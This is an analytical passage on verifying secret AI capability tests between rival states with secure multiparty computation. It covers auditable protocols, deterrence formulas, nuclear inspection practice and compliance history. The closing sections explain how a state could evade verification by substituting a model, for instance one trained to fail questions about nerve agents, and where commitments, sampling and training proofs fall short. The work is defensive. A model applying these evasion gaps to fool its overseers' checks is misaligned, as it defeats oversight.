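A certificate can only support an accusation of cheating. Governments that took no part in the test may want to know whether the announced score is right, and they cannot learn this from the absence of a certificate. It may be missing because nobody cheated, because a cheater escaped detection, or because A and B agreed on a false score that both hoped would reassure their neighbours.

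In 2014, Baum, Damgård and Orlandi presented publicly auditable MPC, which lets anyone check from a public record that the output is correct, even if every computing party was corrupt. They extended SPDZ with commitments that outsiders can add together and multiply by known numbers, just as the parties do with their shares. If A's share of a value is 12 and B's is 18, the auditor can combine the two commitments into a commitment to 30 without learning any of the three numbers.

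After preprocessing, a SPDZ computation consists only of linear steps and the opening of masked numbers. If the parties post these numbers on a public bulletin board, an auditor can repeat every step on the commitments and obtain a commitment to the score. The parties then open this commitment, which they cannot do to any other score. The auditor therefore does not have to trust the MACs, which A and B could forge by pooling their shares of the key.

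| | Certificate of cheating | Auditable record |
|---|---|---|
| What it proves | A named party broke the protocol | The score follows from the inputs the parties committed to |
| When it exists | Only if a party caught the cheater | After every completed run |
| If A and B agree on a false score | No evidence | The audit fails |
| If a party entered the wrong input | No evidence | The audit succeeds |
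| If the parties pooled their secrets | No evidence | The audit succeeds |

A failed audit may not show who was responsible. According to the comparison by Rivinius and colleagues, the 2014 protocol lets outsiders verify the result but not identify the culprit. Their own protocol publishes commitments to each party's individual shares, so anyone can check what each party did. If a run fails, outsiders can identify as many cheaters as were needed to stop it, and possibly also parties that tried unsuccessfully to stop it. This holds even if all the computing parties are corrupt, and it covers preprocessing and key generation as well as the online phase.

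Rivinius and colleagues designed the protocol for clients who send encrypted inputs to a group of servers, as in an auction. If only states A and B ran it, either could sabotage a run and keep it from finishing, but the protocol would still publicly identify the cheater.

Rivinius and colleagues say their paper includes the first benchmarks for a SPDZ-type protocol in which outsiders can identify cheaters. They conclude that it needs "reasonably more communication, memory and runtime compared to plain SPDZ". Rivinius's later protocol was several times slower than SPDZ in the online phase, which gives some idea of the scale. Neither group tested a transformer, where the number of comparisons could make the overhead larger. Work on auditable protocols continues, most recently in Baum and Zok's *Efficient, UC-secure and Publicly Auditable MPC from OLE & VOLE-in-the-head* (2026).

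### Who would act as judge

Cryptographers often don't specify who the judge is, because anyone can run the judging program and get the same answer. This helps states, which seldom accept each other's investigators. In 2010, an international team led by South Korea concluded that a North Korean torpedo had sunk the South Korean warship *Cheonan*. North Korea denied it, and the UN Security Council condemned the attack without saying who had carried it out. Other governments could not easily repeat the team's work on the wreck, but they would be able to check a cryptographic certificate on their own computers.

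The treaty would have to include the exact version of the judge's program. Otherwise, B could publish its own program that finds A guilty. The states would also have to agree on the consequences of a verdict, and a third government could accept the mathematics and still decline to act on the verdict.

### What a public record gives away

A certificate from the preprocessing contains only discarded random numbers, but an auditable record of the whole run reveals more. In the protocol by Rivinius and colleagues, the parties submit their inputs as ciphertexts, so if A and B used it directly, A's weights would appear on a public board in encrypted form. Every intelligence service could copy them and wait for the encryption to break. Everyone would also see the size and structure of A's model and the number and length of B's questions, which otherwise only the two states would learn. For simplicity,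 Rivinius and colleagues also assume that the output is public, so A and B would need the protocol to mask the score if they wanted to keep it to themselves.

A and B could instead keep the full signed record to themselves and give several other governments only its hash on the day of the test. Either state could release the record in a dispute, and the hash would prove that nobody had changed it since. Outsiders could audit the test only if A or B released the record, so they would not catch a false score that both states had agreed on.

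### "Our key was stolen"

All this evidence depends on signatures. If A publishes a certificate against B, B can reply that someone stole its signing key and that A forged the messages. The proofs of defamation-freeness do not rule this out, because they assume that nobody else has an honest party's key.

B could plausibly claim that its signing key was stolen. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, carried valid signatures made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese companies. In 2023, Microsoft disclosed that hackers it linked to China had obtained one of its signing keys and used it to get into email accounts of US government agencies. B's key might really be stolen, and A would be the obvious suspect.

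Better key management would make the excuse that a key was stolen less believable. Each state could create a new key for every test, hand over the public half in person before witnesses, and destroy the secret half afterward. It could also divide the key between several agencies, so that a thief would have to break into all of them. The treaty could make each state answerable for everything signed with its key until it reports a theft.

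If both states deposit a hash of the signed record as soon as they finish step 4, and the hashes match, B has confirmed the record through its diplomats as well as with its key. B could then no longer claim that A forged the messages afterwards. If the hashes do not match, the states would have to stop before entering any secrets, and outsiders would again not know whom to blame.

### Why deposits fit states badly

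Several researchers would like certificates to trigger automatic penalties. Faust and colleagues mention smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and can hold money. Each party would deposit money before the run, and the program would confiscate the deposit of anyone named in a valid certificate.

If an honest run is worth 0 and a cheater loses only the deposit, Asharov and Orlandi's formula requires the deposit to exceed (1 − ε)/ε times the gain from successful cheating. If B valued A's weights at 10 billion dollars, it would have to deposit more than 15 billion at ε = 0.4, or about 1.1 billion at ε = 0.9. A government could raise either sum, but it is unclear whether anyone could put a price on a military advantage, and B would have an incentive to understate its value.

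Somebody would also have to hold the money. In 2022, Western governments froze about 300 billion dollars in reserves that Russia's central bank held abroad. After that, few rivals of the West would leave billions where another government could reach them. A smart contract could hold the money without a bank, but governments can pressure the companies and people who run a blockchain. The contract would also pay out on a valid certificate before anyone could investigate whether a faulty processor or a stolen key had caused it.

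## Deterrence factors and the detection goals of arms-control verification

If A and B will not put up deposits, the penalty for cheating has to come from governments, through exposure, sanctions or an end to cooperation. Arms control treaties have relied on such penalties for decades. Nuclear inspectors also accept that they may miss a violation, and they state their detection goals as probabilities, usually no higher than 0.9. A covertly secure protocol with ε = 0.9 can therefore look like something diplomats already accept.

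### How nuclear inspectors state their goals

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) explains how inspectors plan their visits around an amount of material, a length of time and a probability of detection.

The amount is the "significant quantity", roughly what a state would need for one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture. The time depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into metal bomb parts. The estimates assume the state has already built the necessary plants and tested the rest of the weapon.

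| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| The same, as pure compounds or scrap | the same | 1 to 3 weeks |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | the same | 1 to 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

Detection is timely only if other governments can still act before the state has a weapon, so a store of plutonium metal needs far more frequent visits than a store of fresh reactor fuel.

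Inspectors rarely have time to measure every container, so they pick some at random. The IAEA commonly aims for a detection probability of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9, and calculates the number of containers to check as

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Inspectors need to check about N(1 − β^(1/D)) containers, where N is the number of containers, D is the number a state would have to empty to get a significant quantity, and β is the acceptable chance of missing all of the emptied ones. Suppose a store has 200 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium each. A significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kilograms, so a state must empty four containers to get it. For a 90 percent chance of picking at least one of the four, inspectors have to check 88 containers. For 50 percent they need 32, and for 20 percent they need 11.

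If one empty container were enough, the formula would become n = N × (1 − β), and inspectors would have to check nine containers out of ten for a 90 percent chance of finding it. Cut-and-choose with ten copies gives the same result, because B opens nine and misses a single rigged copy one time in ten. The cryptographic check is more reliable in one respect, because B can tell exactly whether an opened copy matches the agreed computation. A state can take a little plutonium from every container and hope that the inspectors' instruments are too imprecise to detect the loss, so the IAEA warns that the detection probability it achieves may be lower than the one it planned for.

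Imprecise instruments also cause false alarms. In a plant that handles powders and liquids, inspectors compare measurements with the plant's records, and the two never match exactly. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 3 kilograms. If the inspectors raise an alarm whenever at least 7 kilograms seem to be missing, an honest plant will set it off about 1 percent of the time, which is the IAEA's example of an acceptable rate. But they will detect a theft of 8 kilograms only 63 percent of the time. Lowering the limit to 5 kilograms raises that to 84 percent, but honest plants will set off about five times as many false alarms.

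The IAEA expects better detection to deter more states, but it calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable". Aumann and Lindell's term "deterrence factor" is less cautious, since the factor, ε, measures only how likely cheating is to be detected, not how far that deters it.

### What counts as effective verification

During the Cold War, American officials had to decide how much detection was enough. *SALT II*, a US paper on verifying the 1979 treaty on long-range missiles and bombers, calls verification adequate if the chance of timely discovery is high enough to deter a significant violation. Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, gave the best-known definition of the later American standard, "effective verification", when he defended the INF Treaty before the Senate in 1988. The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500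 kilometres. Nitze said verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit of the violation.

According to a study by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, the terms "adequacy" and "effectiveness" reflected different views of military power. Those who spoke of adequacy believed that small changes made little difference between arsenals that were already huge, while those who spoke of effectiveness believed that even a small advantage could matter. SIPRI concluded that the only workable standard is to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond appropriately. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* objected that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant and that verification had not deterred them.

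Nitze's test suits A and B well because it depends on whether a violator keeps the benefit. A would hardly care if B learned a single weight of A's model. If B copied the whole model, the violation would be significant by any definition, and A could not take the copy back.

The strategist Fred Iklé had already argued that timely detection was insufficient. In a 1960 RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, he wrote that the risk of detection would deter a potential violator only if it also feared consequences that outweighed its gains. He published the argument in *Foreign Affairs* in 1961 as "After Detection—What?", writing that a violator might expect to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

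Iklé had little faith in world opinion, because people forget quickly. He expected sanctions to work better on cautious governments than on adventurous ones, and thought that injured states would be reluctant to keep them up at the expense of other interests. He also distinguished two kinds of military response, as Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. Restorative measures only restore the pre-treaty situation, for instance by letting the injured state build the weapons it had given up. A violator can then tell itself "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punitive measures leave the violator worse off than if it had complied. However, the injured state must be ready to spend more on defence and risk an arms race, and a violator may doubt that it will.

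### From detection to deterrence

For covert security to deter a government, five things have to be true.

1. The protocol catches cheating with probability ε.
2. It names the right state.
3. Other governments believe the accusation.
4. They, or the victim, punish the cheater.
5. The punishment outweighs what the cheater hoped to gain.

A mathematical proof can establish that the protocol detects cheating and correctly identifies the state responsible. A certificate that anyone can check makes the accusation easier to believe. No protocol influences whether governments act on the accusation or how severely they punish the cheating.

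Let G be the value of cheating successfully, P the loss from punishment, and 0 the value of an honest run. Suppose a caught cheater gains nothing, as in the strong explicit-cheat formulation. It gains G with probability 1 − ε and loses P with probability ε, so Asharov and Orlandi's condition for honesty to pay becomes

ε > G/(G + P)

If a caught cheater keeps what it stole, as the explicit-cheat formulation allows, it gains G in every case and loses P with probability ε. Cheating does not pay if

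G − εP < 0, so ε > G/P

This is impossible when the punishment P is no larger than the gain G, because ε cannot exceed 1. Even certain detection would then not deter cheating.

If punishment follows detection only with probability q, the cheater expects to lose qP, which replaces P in both formulas.

| Gain G | Penalty P | Chance of punishment q | Required ε if a caught cheater gains nothing | Required ε if it keeps what it stole |
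|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100% | above 0.5 | impossible |
| 10 | 10 | 50% | above 0.67 | impossible |
| 9 | 1 | 100% | above 0.9 | impossible |
| 10 | 90 | 100% | above 0.10 | above 0.11 |
| 10 | 90 | 10% | above 0.53 | impossible |

If a cheater gains 9 when undetected and incurs a penalty of 1 when detected, cheating breaks even on average under a protocol with a deterrence factor of ε = 0.9, since 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 90, the break-even ε rises from 0.10 to 0.53 if governments punish only one in ten detected cheaters.

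The formulas also assume that a government compares average outcomes. Leaders may take a gamble with a poor average outcome if they think a rival's model will decide a war, or refuse a favorable one if they fear a scandal before an election.

### The same inequality in inspection games

Arms control researchers reached the same threshold long before anyone defined covert security. The US government commissioned game-theoretic studies of inspections in the early 1960s. An inspection game has two players, an inspector with limited resources and a state that may break the rules if it would gain by doing so. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal result as an inspection scheme that induces such a state to comply.

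*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes a basic game in which a state gains d from an undetected violation and loses b from a detected one, and the inspector misses a violation with probability β. The state complies if β < 1/(1 + d/b). With G = d, P = b and ε = 1 − β, this is the condition ε > G/(G + P).

Avenhaus applies similar reasoning to ticket inspectors on Munich's public transport. A passenger has no reason to dodge the fare if the chance of a check, multiplied by the fine, is at least the price of the ticket. With a fare of 3 and a fine of 60, checking one passenger in 20 is enough. This low rate of checks is enough because the transport company can collect the fine.

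Because false alarms can also harm a state that complies, they raise the required detection probability to (d + fα)/(b + d), where α is the chance of a false alarm and f is the state's loss from one. With d = b = 10, f = 5 and α = 1 percent, the threshold rises only from 0.5 to 0.5025.

If every state complied, inspections would produce only false alarms, and the inspector would do better not to inspect. But if it stopped inspecting, states would start to cheat. In Avenhaus's solution, the state violates the treaty with some small probability, and the inspector checks often enough to keep it from doing so more often. The inspector can get full compliance by credibly announcing how strictly it will check. Avenhaus and Morton Canty worked out this version in a 1996 book.

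A covert protocol needs no such announcement. The checks are part of the program that each state runs, take seconds of human attention, and practically never produce a false accusation. Neither A nor B would save anything by skipping them, so each can expect the other to check every time.

### Time to respond

The formulas match, but the gain arises differently. A state that diverts nuclear material has to collect it, convert it and build a weapon, so Avenhaus models the gain as growing with time. Suppose a state gains d from a full year of undetected violation and loses b when inspectors detect it, which they always do at the end of the year. Without earlier inspections, the state complies only if b is larger than d.

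One reliable visit during the year, at a time the state can observe, halves the penalty needed. If the inspectors come after six months, a violation that starts in January or July lasts half a year. If they come at a random time and the state has to plan without knowing when, the penalty needed is only about 37 percent of d. More frequent visits thus make up for weak punishment. *Timely inspection and deterrence* studies a related case, in which inspectors must detect a violation within a critical time to meet the agreement's objectives.

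For stolen weights, the critical time is practically zero, because B can copy them to another machine within minutes and then has everything it wanted. Later inspections cannot reduce that gain, since inspectors cannot dismantle a copied file as they could a centrifuge. If A does not detect the cheating during the run, it may never learn of it, whereas a state that deceives arms inspectors once may still be caught at a later inspection.

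When the strong formulation detects cheating, it does better than inspections. It catches the cheater before the secret leaves A's machine, so A does not need time to respond. It also passes Nitze's test in those cases, because the cheater gets no benefit. With ε = 0.9, however, it fails the test completely in one attempt out of ten.

The comparison is less clear-cut if cheating targets the score. If A falsifies it to hide a dangerous capability, B still has time to notice other signs in intelligence reports or in how A uses the model. This kind of cheating resembles an ordinary treaty violation, so the arms control analogy fits it better.

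### Many inspections against one success

A state that wants a significant quantity may have to escape detection repeatedly. If ten inspections each have an independent 20 percent chance (the lowest of the IAEA's common levels) of finding a violation, the chance of escaping all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. Ten such inspections therefore deter about as well as a single run with ε = 0.9. At the 0.5 level, the chance of escaping all ten falls to about one in a thousand.

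B needs to succeed only once to get the weights. If A tested its model with ten rival states, each using a protocol with ε = 0.9, and all ten cheated, the chance that at least one would get the weights would be 65 percent. The risk also grows if a treaty lets a caught cheater accept its penalty and try again. At the same ε, seven attempts would give B a 52 percent chance of success.

In practice, nuclear inspections are not independent, and their detection probability doesn't help if inspectors look in the wrong place. Before 1991, the IAEA regularly inspected the nuclear material Iraq had declared while Iraq worked on a bomb elsewhere. The IAEA says the discovery of undeclared material and activities in some states led it to widen its methods and, in 1997, to offer states an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. By contrast, ε covers every feasible way to break the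 protocol, including ways nobody has thought of. A covert protocol gives a weaker guarantee than a good series of inspections, but A can know exactly what that guarantee is.

### What an alarm proves

Detection accuracy makes a protocol's false alarms negligible by definition. This makes its accusations worth much more than an inspector's.

Suppose one state in a thousand diverts nuclear material in a given year, and inspectors detect diversion with probability 0.9 and raise false alarms for 1 percent of the states that do not divert. Among a million states, inspectors would raise 900 true alarms and 9,990 false ones. Only about 8 percent of alarms would correspond to real diversions, so punishing every alarm would mostly punish innocent states. The IAEA therefore treats an alarm as a reason to investigate.

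Suppose the same share of states cheats in a covert protocol with ε = 0.9. Some alarms would be false, because processors and programs can fail, and the protocol treats a state with a faulty chip as a cheater. If such failures caused a false accusation in one run in 10,000, about 90 percent of alarms would be correct. That is reliable enough to stop the tests and demand an explanation, but probably not to impose severe sanctions unless the states also follow up the alarm as inspectors do.

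### Making cheating less attractive

A defender of covert security can answer that A and B could change the numbers. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) makes a similar point about treaties, with a framework that includes the effect of inspections on the value of a violation as well as on the chance of detecting it. For example, a factory that must stay hidden is usually smaller and slower.

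The states could use covert security only for runs in which little is at stake. B could write new questions for every test, so that A would not benefit from training on stolen ones. The parts of the protocol that protect the weights could keep malicious security, as they do in the garbled-circuit protocol if A builds the circuits. These two measures would reduce G considerably, although questions about nerve agents would still contain dangerous knowledge after the test. Testing an outdated model would also lower the stakes, but B presumably wants to test the model that worries it.

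The states can also split the secret over many runs. Aumann and Lindell prove that protocols meeting either explicit-cheat formulation keep their guarantees when run one after another. Suppose B divides its 1,000 questions into 20 runs of 50, each with its own preprocessing and keys, and the states stop for good as soon as one catches the other. If A cheats in every run, it gets the questions of the first run with probability 1 − ε, those of the first two with probability (1 − ε)², and so on. On average it gets at most (1 − ε)/ε blocks of 50 questions.

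| ε | Average number of blocks stolen, out of 20 | Chance of stealing all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 1 in 27,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 in a million |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 in 10²⁰ |

This protects the questions well even with a low ε. It also limits false scores, since each undetected success can change at most 50 points out of 1,000.

The weights are harder to split, because the model needs all of them to answer a single question. The states could treat each layer as a separate run and keep the intermediate results in shares between runs. This would protect the model's secrecy, since with 32 layers and ε = 0.5, the chance of stealing even half of them would be one in 65,536. However, the score would remain exposed, because B could spoil every answer by tampering with one layer, and it would succeed half the time.

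The states could also choose a higher ε. At ε = 0.99, a penalty barely larger than a hundredth of the gain would be enough. Cut-and-choose needs about a hundred copies to reach this level, and the extra work required for full malicious security has fallen so much that the states would usually do better to choose that instead.

Finally, A and B will probably deal with each other for many years. If B expects 20 more useful tests, losing them is part of the penalty for cheating. But this argument fails in the case where A needs it most, the theft of the model's weights. Once B has the weights, it can test the model itself as often as it likes, so it loses very little if A ends the tests. The threat works better against a state that cheats only to change a score or to see the questions. The argument also assumes that the victim would carry out the threat, which Iklé doubted.

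### What happened to violators

In *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, the National Institute for Public Policy studies violations by Germany after the Treaty of Versailles, the Soviet Union, Iraq and North Korea. For each, it asks why deterrence failed, how others responded, and whether the violator cared more about the outcome than those trying to enforce the agreement did. The table covers the Soviet, Iraqi and North Korean cases and three others that involved nuclear weapons or the missiles that carry them.

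| Violation | How it came to light | Response | What the violator kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, which broke the 1972 treaty on missile defence | American satellites, 1983 | Diplomatic protests, and an American refusal to conclude further strategic treaties until Moscow removed it | Nothing. Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and took the radar down |
| Iraq's secret weapons programme | Inspections after the 1991 Gulf War | Destruction of the plants, and sanctions until 2003 | No weapons |
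| North Korea's undeclared plutonium | IAEA measurements, 1992 | A 1994 deal that offered oil and reactors, then sanctions after its first nuclear test in 2006 | Nuclear weapons |
| Iran's undeclared nuclear work | Exiles and the IAEA, 2002–2003 | UN sanctions from 2006, a deal in 2015, Israeli and American bombing in 2025 | Its engineers' knowledge |
| South Korea's enrichment experiments | Its own declaration, 2004 | The IAEA's board expressed serious concern and took no further action | Nothing of military value |
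| Russian cruise missile that broke the INF Treaty | American accusation, 2014 | Limited sanctions, and American withdrawal from the treaty in 2019 | The missile |

The United States had evidence in all of these cases. Severe punishment followed in two, but detection was not the only cause in either. The UN first imposed sanctions on Iraq for invading Kuwait, and inspectors could search the country only because it had lost the war. Iran's punishment began several years after the discovery.

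Responses were also slow. The Soviet Union took six years to admit to the radar. The State Department declared Russia in violation of the INF Treaty in each of its annual reports from 2014 to 2017, according to Russia Matters, a website based at Harvard. Russia denied the violation and later deployed the missile. When the United States finally left the treaty, it regained the right to build similar missiles, the kind of restorative measure that Iklé thought would not deter violations.

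Roberts explains that coalitions against violators are weak partly because states that a violation does not threaten have little reason to help punish it. Middle Eastern countries took little interest in North Korea's plutonium, and East Asian countries in Iraq's weapons. Governments have also doubted American evidence, as when the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts adds that some must have found it more convenient to argue about evidence than to act on it. A certificate of cheating would remove this excuse, but governments could still find others.

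The record probably understates how well deterrence works, because it omits states that were deterred. Roberts notes that the many arms control agreements since 1961 have produced a good deal of compliance, and that the chief American negotiator credited the threat of sanctions with bringing North Korea to the 1994 deal. Violations also tend to come from governments that expect to get away with them. The cases therefore show what usually happens when the fear of punishment has failed, but not how often it works.

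The Soviet and Russian cases are the closest to that of A and B, since nobody could bomb or impoverish a superpower as they could Iraq. The main penalty in both cases was losing cooperation that the violator had wanted. The Soviet Union gave up a radar because it wanted new treaties. A state that has just obtained its rival's best model has much less to lose. A War on the Rocks essay on verifying AI agreements proposes that the parties define a significant breach and its consequences in advance, which would at least shorten the argument after a detection. The essay adds that verification cannot create a mutual interest in restraint where there is none.

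## Why malicious security cannot stop a party from substituting its model

A penalty can deter cheating only if someone can detect it. State A can falsify its score in a way no protocol can detect, by entering a different model and then following every instruction exactly. Cryptographers call this input substitution, and malicious security allows it.

### Why every check passes

In the ideal model, where a trusted party computes the score, Aumann and Lindell let a corrupt party send "some other input of the same length" in place of its real one. Suppose A's real weights are x, but A runs the honest program with other weights, x′.

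1. A protocol is secure if, for every attack on it, a simulator in the ideal model can bring about the same result.
2. For this attack, the simulator sends x′ to the trusted party.
3. The trusted party scores x′ correctly, so B gets the same score as in the real run.
4. The two results match, so the attack does not violate the definition.

A stricter security definition would not help. A sends exactly the messages that an honest state with the weights x′ would send, so any test inside the protocol that rejected A would also reject the honest state. B needs information from outside the run to tell the two apart.

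In the SPDZ example, A entered the weight 30 by announcing 30 − 52, or 79 modulo 101. To enter 20 instead, A announces 20 − 52, or 69, which looks no more suspicious to B than 79. The parties then hold shares of 20 and of its correct tag, 7 × 20 = 39 modulo 101, and every later MAC check passes.

Covert security does not stop a party from substituting its model either. It requires the protocol to catch cheating with probability at least ε × Δ, where ε is the deterrence factor and Δ measures how distinguishable the real run is from the ideal one. When a party swaps its model, the two runs match, so Δ is 0 and the protocol does not have to catch the swap, even if ε = 1.

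The rule about length hardly restricts A. It could enter a snapshot of the same model from halfway through training, which has the same number of weights. It could also make a small model look like a large one by adding layers whose output weights are all zero. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to the numbers it receives, so these extra layers change nothing. The hardest substitute to spot would be a copy of the real model that A had trained further to fail questions about nerve agents, because it would still do well at everything else.

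### Commitments to the weights

A can commit to its weights before the first test, for instance by giving B a hash of them. This fixes one model for all the tests, so A cannot enter a strong model when it wants to impress and a weak one when it has something to hide. But B cannot tell from the commitment which model A chose.

B cannot check the hash because it never sees the weights. If A merely declares a hash, it can hash one file and load another. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) addresses this for weights approved in advance. In its design, the program that loads the weights hashes exactly the bytes it shares with the other parties. But the trusted hardware modules see every input, so A and B would again have to trust a manufacturer.

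The two states could instead compute the hash inside the secure computation, but this is slow. According to *SecDVA* (2026), a paper on data markets, one circuit for the common hash function SHA-256 has 22,573 gates, and an earlier system needed 529 seconds to hash about a million bits. At that rate, with 16-bit weights, hashing the 110 million weights of BERT-base would take ten days, and hashing a model with seven billion weights would take 1.8 years.

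*SecDVA* avoids the hash by using a commitment that the parties can convert into SPDZ shares and tags on their own machines. The commitment therefore covers exactly the numbers that enter the computation, and checking the input takes two rounds of messages. The complete system relies on a dealer that follows the protocol and colludes with nobody, and A and B would have to replace this dealer with a joint protocol.

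Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) address a similar problem with audits in *Holding Secrets Accountable*. If a bank's model rejects a loan and the customer later asks for an explanation, the bank could enter a different model into the audit. Their system, Arc, therefore gives the customer a short cryptographic receipt for the training data, the model and the prediction, and the audit accepts only inputs that match it. They report that Arc checks inputs up to 10,000 times faster than methods based on hashing or homomorphic commitments. Arc also requires identifiable abort for the audit, since otherwise the bank could stop an unfavourable audit without being identified.

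Protocols can also test whether an input has a certain property. *Senate* (2020), a system for joint database queries, needs each party's list to be in ascending order. A malicious party might enter an unsorted list, so an extra circuit compares each entry with the next to check the order. A and B could use such checks to confirm that every weight lies within a permitted range, but this would reveal little about what the model can do. Testing that takes a much larger computation.

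### Conan: testing the committed model

Chen and colleagues designed Conan for cases where a company advertises an accurate model but may quietly use a cheaper one. The company's server corresponds to A and the client to B. Conan makes the server prove its model's accuracy and then answer the client's questions with the same weights.

1. The server commits to its weights through tags like those in Baum and colleagues' protocol for identifying cheaters. Only the client knows the key, so the server would have to guess it to change a weight.
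2. The server proves in zero knowledge that the committed weights answer at least an agreed share of a set of test questions correctly.
3. The client splits its private question into shares. Suppose the weight 30 has to multiply the value 50, of which the server holds 12 and the client 38. The server computes 30 × 12 alone and proves that it did so with the committed weight.
4. The client sends the server its 38 in encrypted form. The server multiplies it by 30 without decrypting it and hides the result with a random number, so that each side ends up with a share of the product.
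5. For comparisons and similar functions, the client builds garbled circuits and the server evaluates them.
6. The client checks all the tags in one batch. A different weight in step 3 or 4 would make the check fail, except with a probability of about one in a trillion.

Chen and colleagues compared steps 3 to 6 with Overdrive, a relative of SPDZ, on two small image classifiers. One has two layers and classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and the other has seven layers and classifies objects in the CIFAR-10 dataset. The Overdrive figures in the table are calculated from the ratios in their paper.

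| Measurement on a local network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment and accuracy proof | 59 s, 102 MB | 71 s, 129 MB |
| One inference with Conan | 7.5 s, 123 MB | 44 s, 1.5 GB |
| One inference with Overdrive | about 2 min, 8.9 GB | about 49 min, 247 GB |

Chen and colleagues took Overdrive's times from another paper, in which it ran on eight processor threads, while Conan used one. This comparison favours Overdrive, so Conan's real lead in running time may be larger. The accuracy proof appears to cover a single test picture, so a proof over a whole test set would take longer, though the server needs to produce it only once.

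Conan also gains much of its speed by assuming that only the server may cheat, which A could not accept. This assumption lets the client hold the whole MAC key, and the parties can skip the sacrifice of triples and several other steps that SPDZ needs. If B were the client and cheated, it could build a garbled circuit that gave it A's hidden intermediate values, much as a dishonest server can in ABY and Delphi. Conan would protect B's questions better than A's weights, which are worth more. MUSE and SIMC make the opposite assumption, that only the client may cheat. Two states need protection against cheating by either side, so they would have to add committed inputs to a protocol such as SPDZ and accept its higher overhead.

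Conan has not run a transformer. Chen and colleagues say it could, but note that a single exponential or division can take up to 11,000 multiplication gates in the kind of circuit Conan uses.

In the accuracy proof, the server can only prove how its model answers questions that it can see, so B cannot use its secret test in step 2. B would have to choose public questions, perhaps from a benchmark on which A has advertised a high score. The proof would then rule out a half-trained snapshot or a model with idle layers, but a model that fails only on questions about nerve agents would pass and then score low on the secret test.

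### Linking the tested model to the one in use

An outside signature could link the committed weights to a known model. Lycklama and colleagues describe systems in which a regulator signs a commitment to a model it has certified, and customers can verify that their private predictions come from that model. A and B have no common regulator. Their inspectors could sign the commitment together, but only if they could find out which model A actually uses.

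Inspectors could have a data centre's servers hash the weights they are running and compare the result with the commitment. A public service usually stores weights as floating-point numbers, while MPC uses whole numbers, so both sides would first have to convert the weights by an agreed rule. The servers belong to A, so their hash is again only a declaration. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the model in an enclave, which could show that the code and weights are the same in the test and in deployment. In 2024 they expected minimal versions soon, though their doubts about the security of existing chips apply here too.

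Analysts could use the network taps that Baker and colleagues propose to check whether a cluster ran only the work that A had declared. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed both the taps and the analysis as open research problems. Even perfect taps would cover only data centres that B knows about, so A could run the tested model in one of those and a stronger model in a hidden one. B would need other methods, such as intelligence, to find hidden data centres.

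B can also examine the output of A's model if A offers the model to the public. Zhou and colleagues audited nine companies that served Meta's open Llama models in 2024. At 11 of 31 access points, the answers differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. The test compares samples from the service with samples from the reference weights, and with about ten samples per prompt it caught the typical alteration 77 percent of the time. Another method can tell 42 model versions apart with over 95 percent accuracy after eight exchanges.

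If A's model is secret, B has no reference weights to compare with the committed ones. B could instead collect answers from A's public service and enter them as a secret input to the MPC protocol, which would compute how probable each answer is under the committed weights. This takes one pass through the model per answer, much less computation than generating the answer again. The protocol would need to reveal only a single figure for the overall match. But Zhou and colleagues note that small numerical differences between machines already disturb tests based on probabilities, and MPC's whole-number arithmetic would add more.

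This comparison would also be weakest on the subjects B most needs to check. A public service normally refuses questions about nerve agents, so B can compare only answers to harmless questions, and a model that A had trained to fail on one subject might answer those the same way as the original. If A uses the model only in its armed forces, B cannot collect any answers.

A proof that a particular model produced an answer would be stronger evidence than samples. Zhou and colleagues report zero-knowledge proofs for models with up to 13 billion weights, each made in less than 15 minutes. TOPLOC, which needs much less computation, publishes short fingerprints of the model's intermediate values. Both methods need the provider's cooperation, which a treaty could require for answers from A's public service but hardly for secret military use. Statistical sampling is the only one of the 50 defences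 in Zhou and colleagues' survey that lets a customer check which model it got without the provider's help.

For a proof of training, A would save snapshots of the model and a log of the data during training. A verifier would rerun randomly chosen stretches of the training and check that each leads from one snapshot to the next. This could show that the committed weights came from a training run of the declared size. If A later trained the model to fail chemistry questions, that training would have to appear in the log, and the verifier could look for it in the data.

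The verifier would need a computing cluster that both states trust, because A's data and snapshots are secret too. Baker and colleagues also call for tests that detect code and data designed to fool such a partial rerun. Until such tests exist, A could perhaps construct a training history that looks genuine but leads to a weaker model. Even a genuine history would not prove much about which model A deploys, since A could have trained a second model or continued training the first one after the test.

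### What B can extract through permitted answers

B can also substitute its input, entering any questions, including ones meant only to extract information from the model. If the information comes from the agreed output, the protocol has worked correctly. Chen and colleagues state that model extraction of this kind is outside the scope of every secure inference system based on two-party computation.

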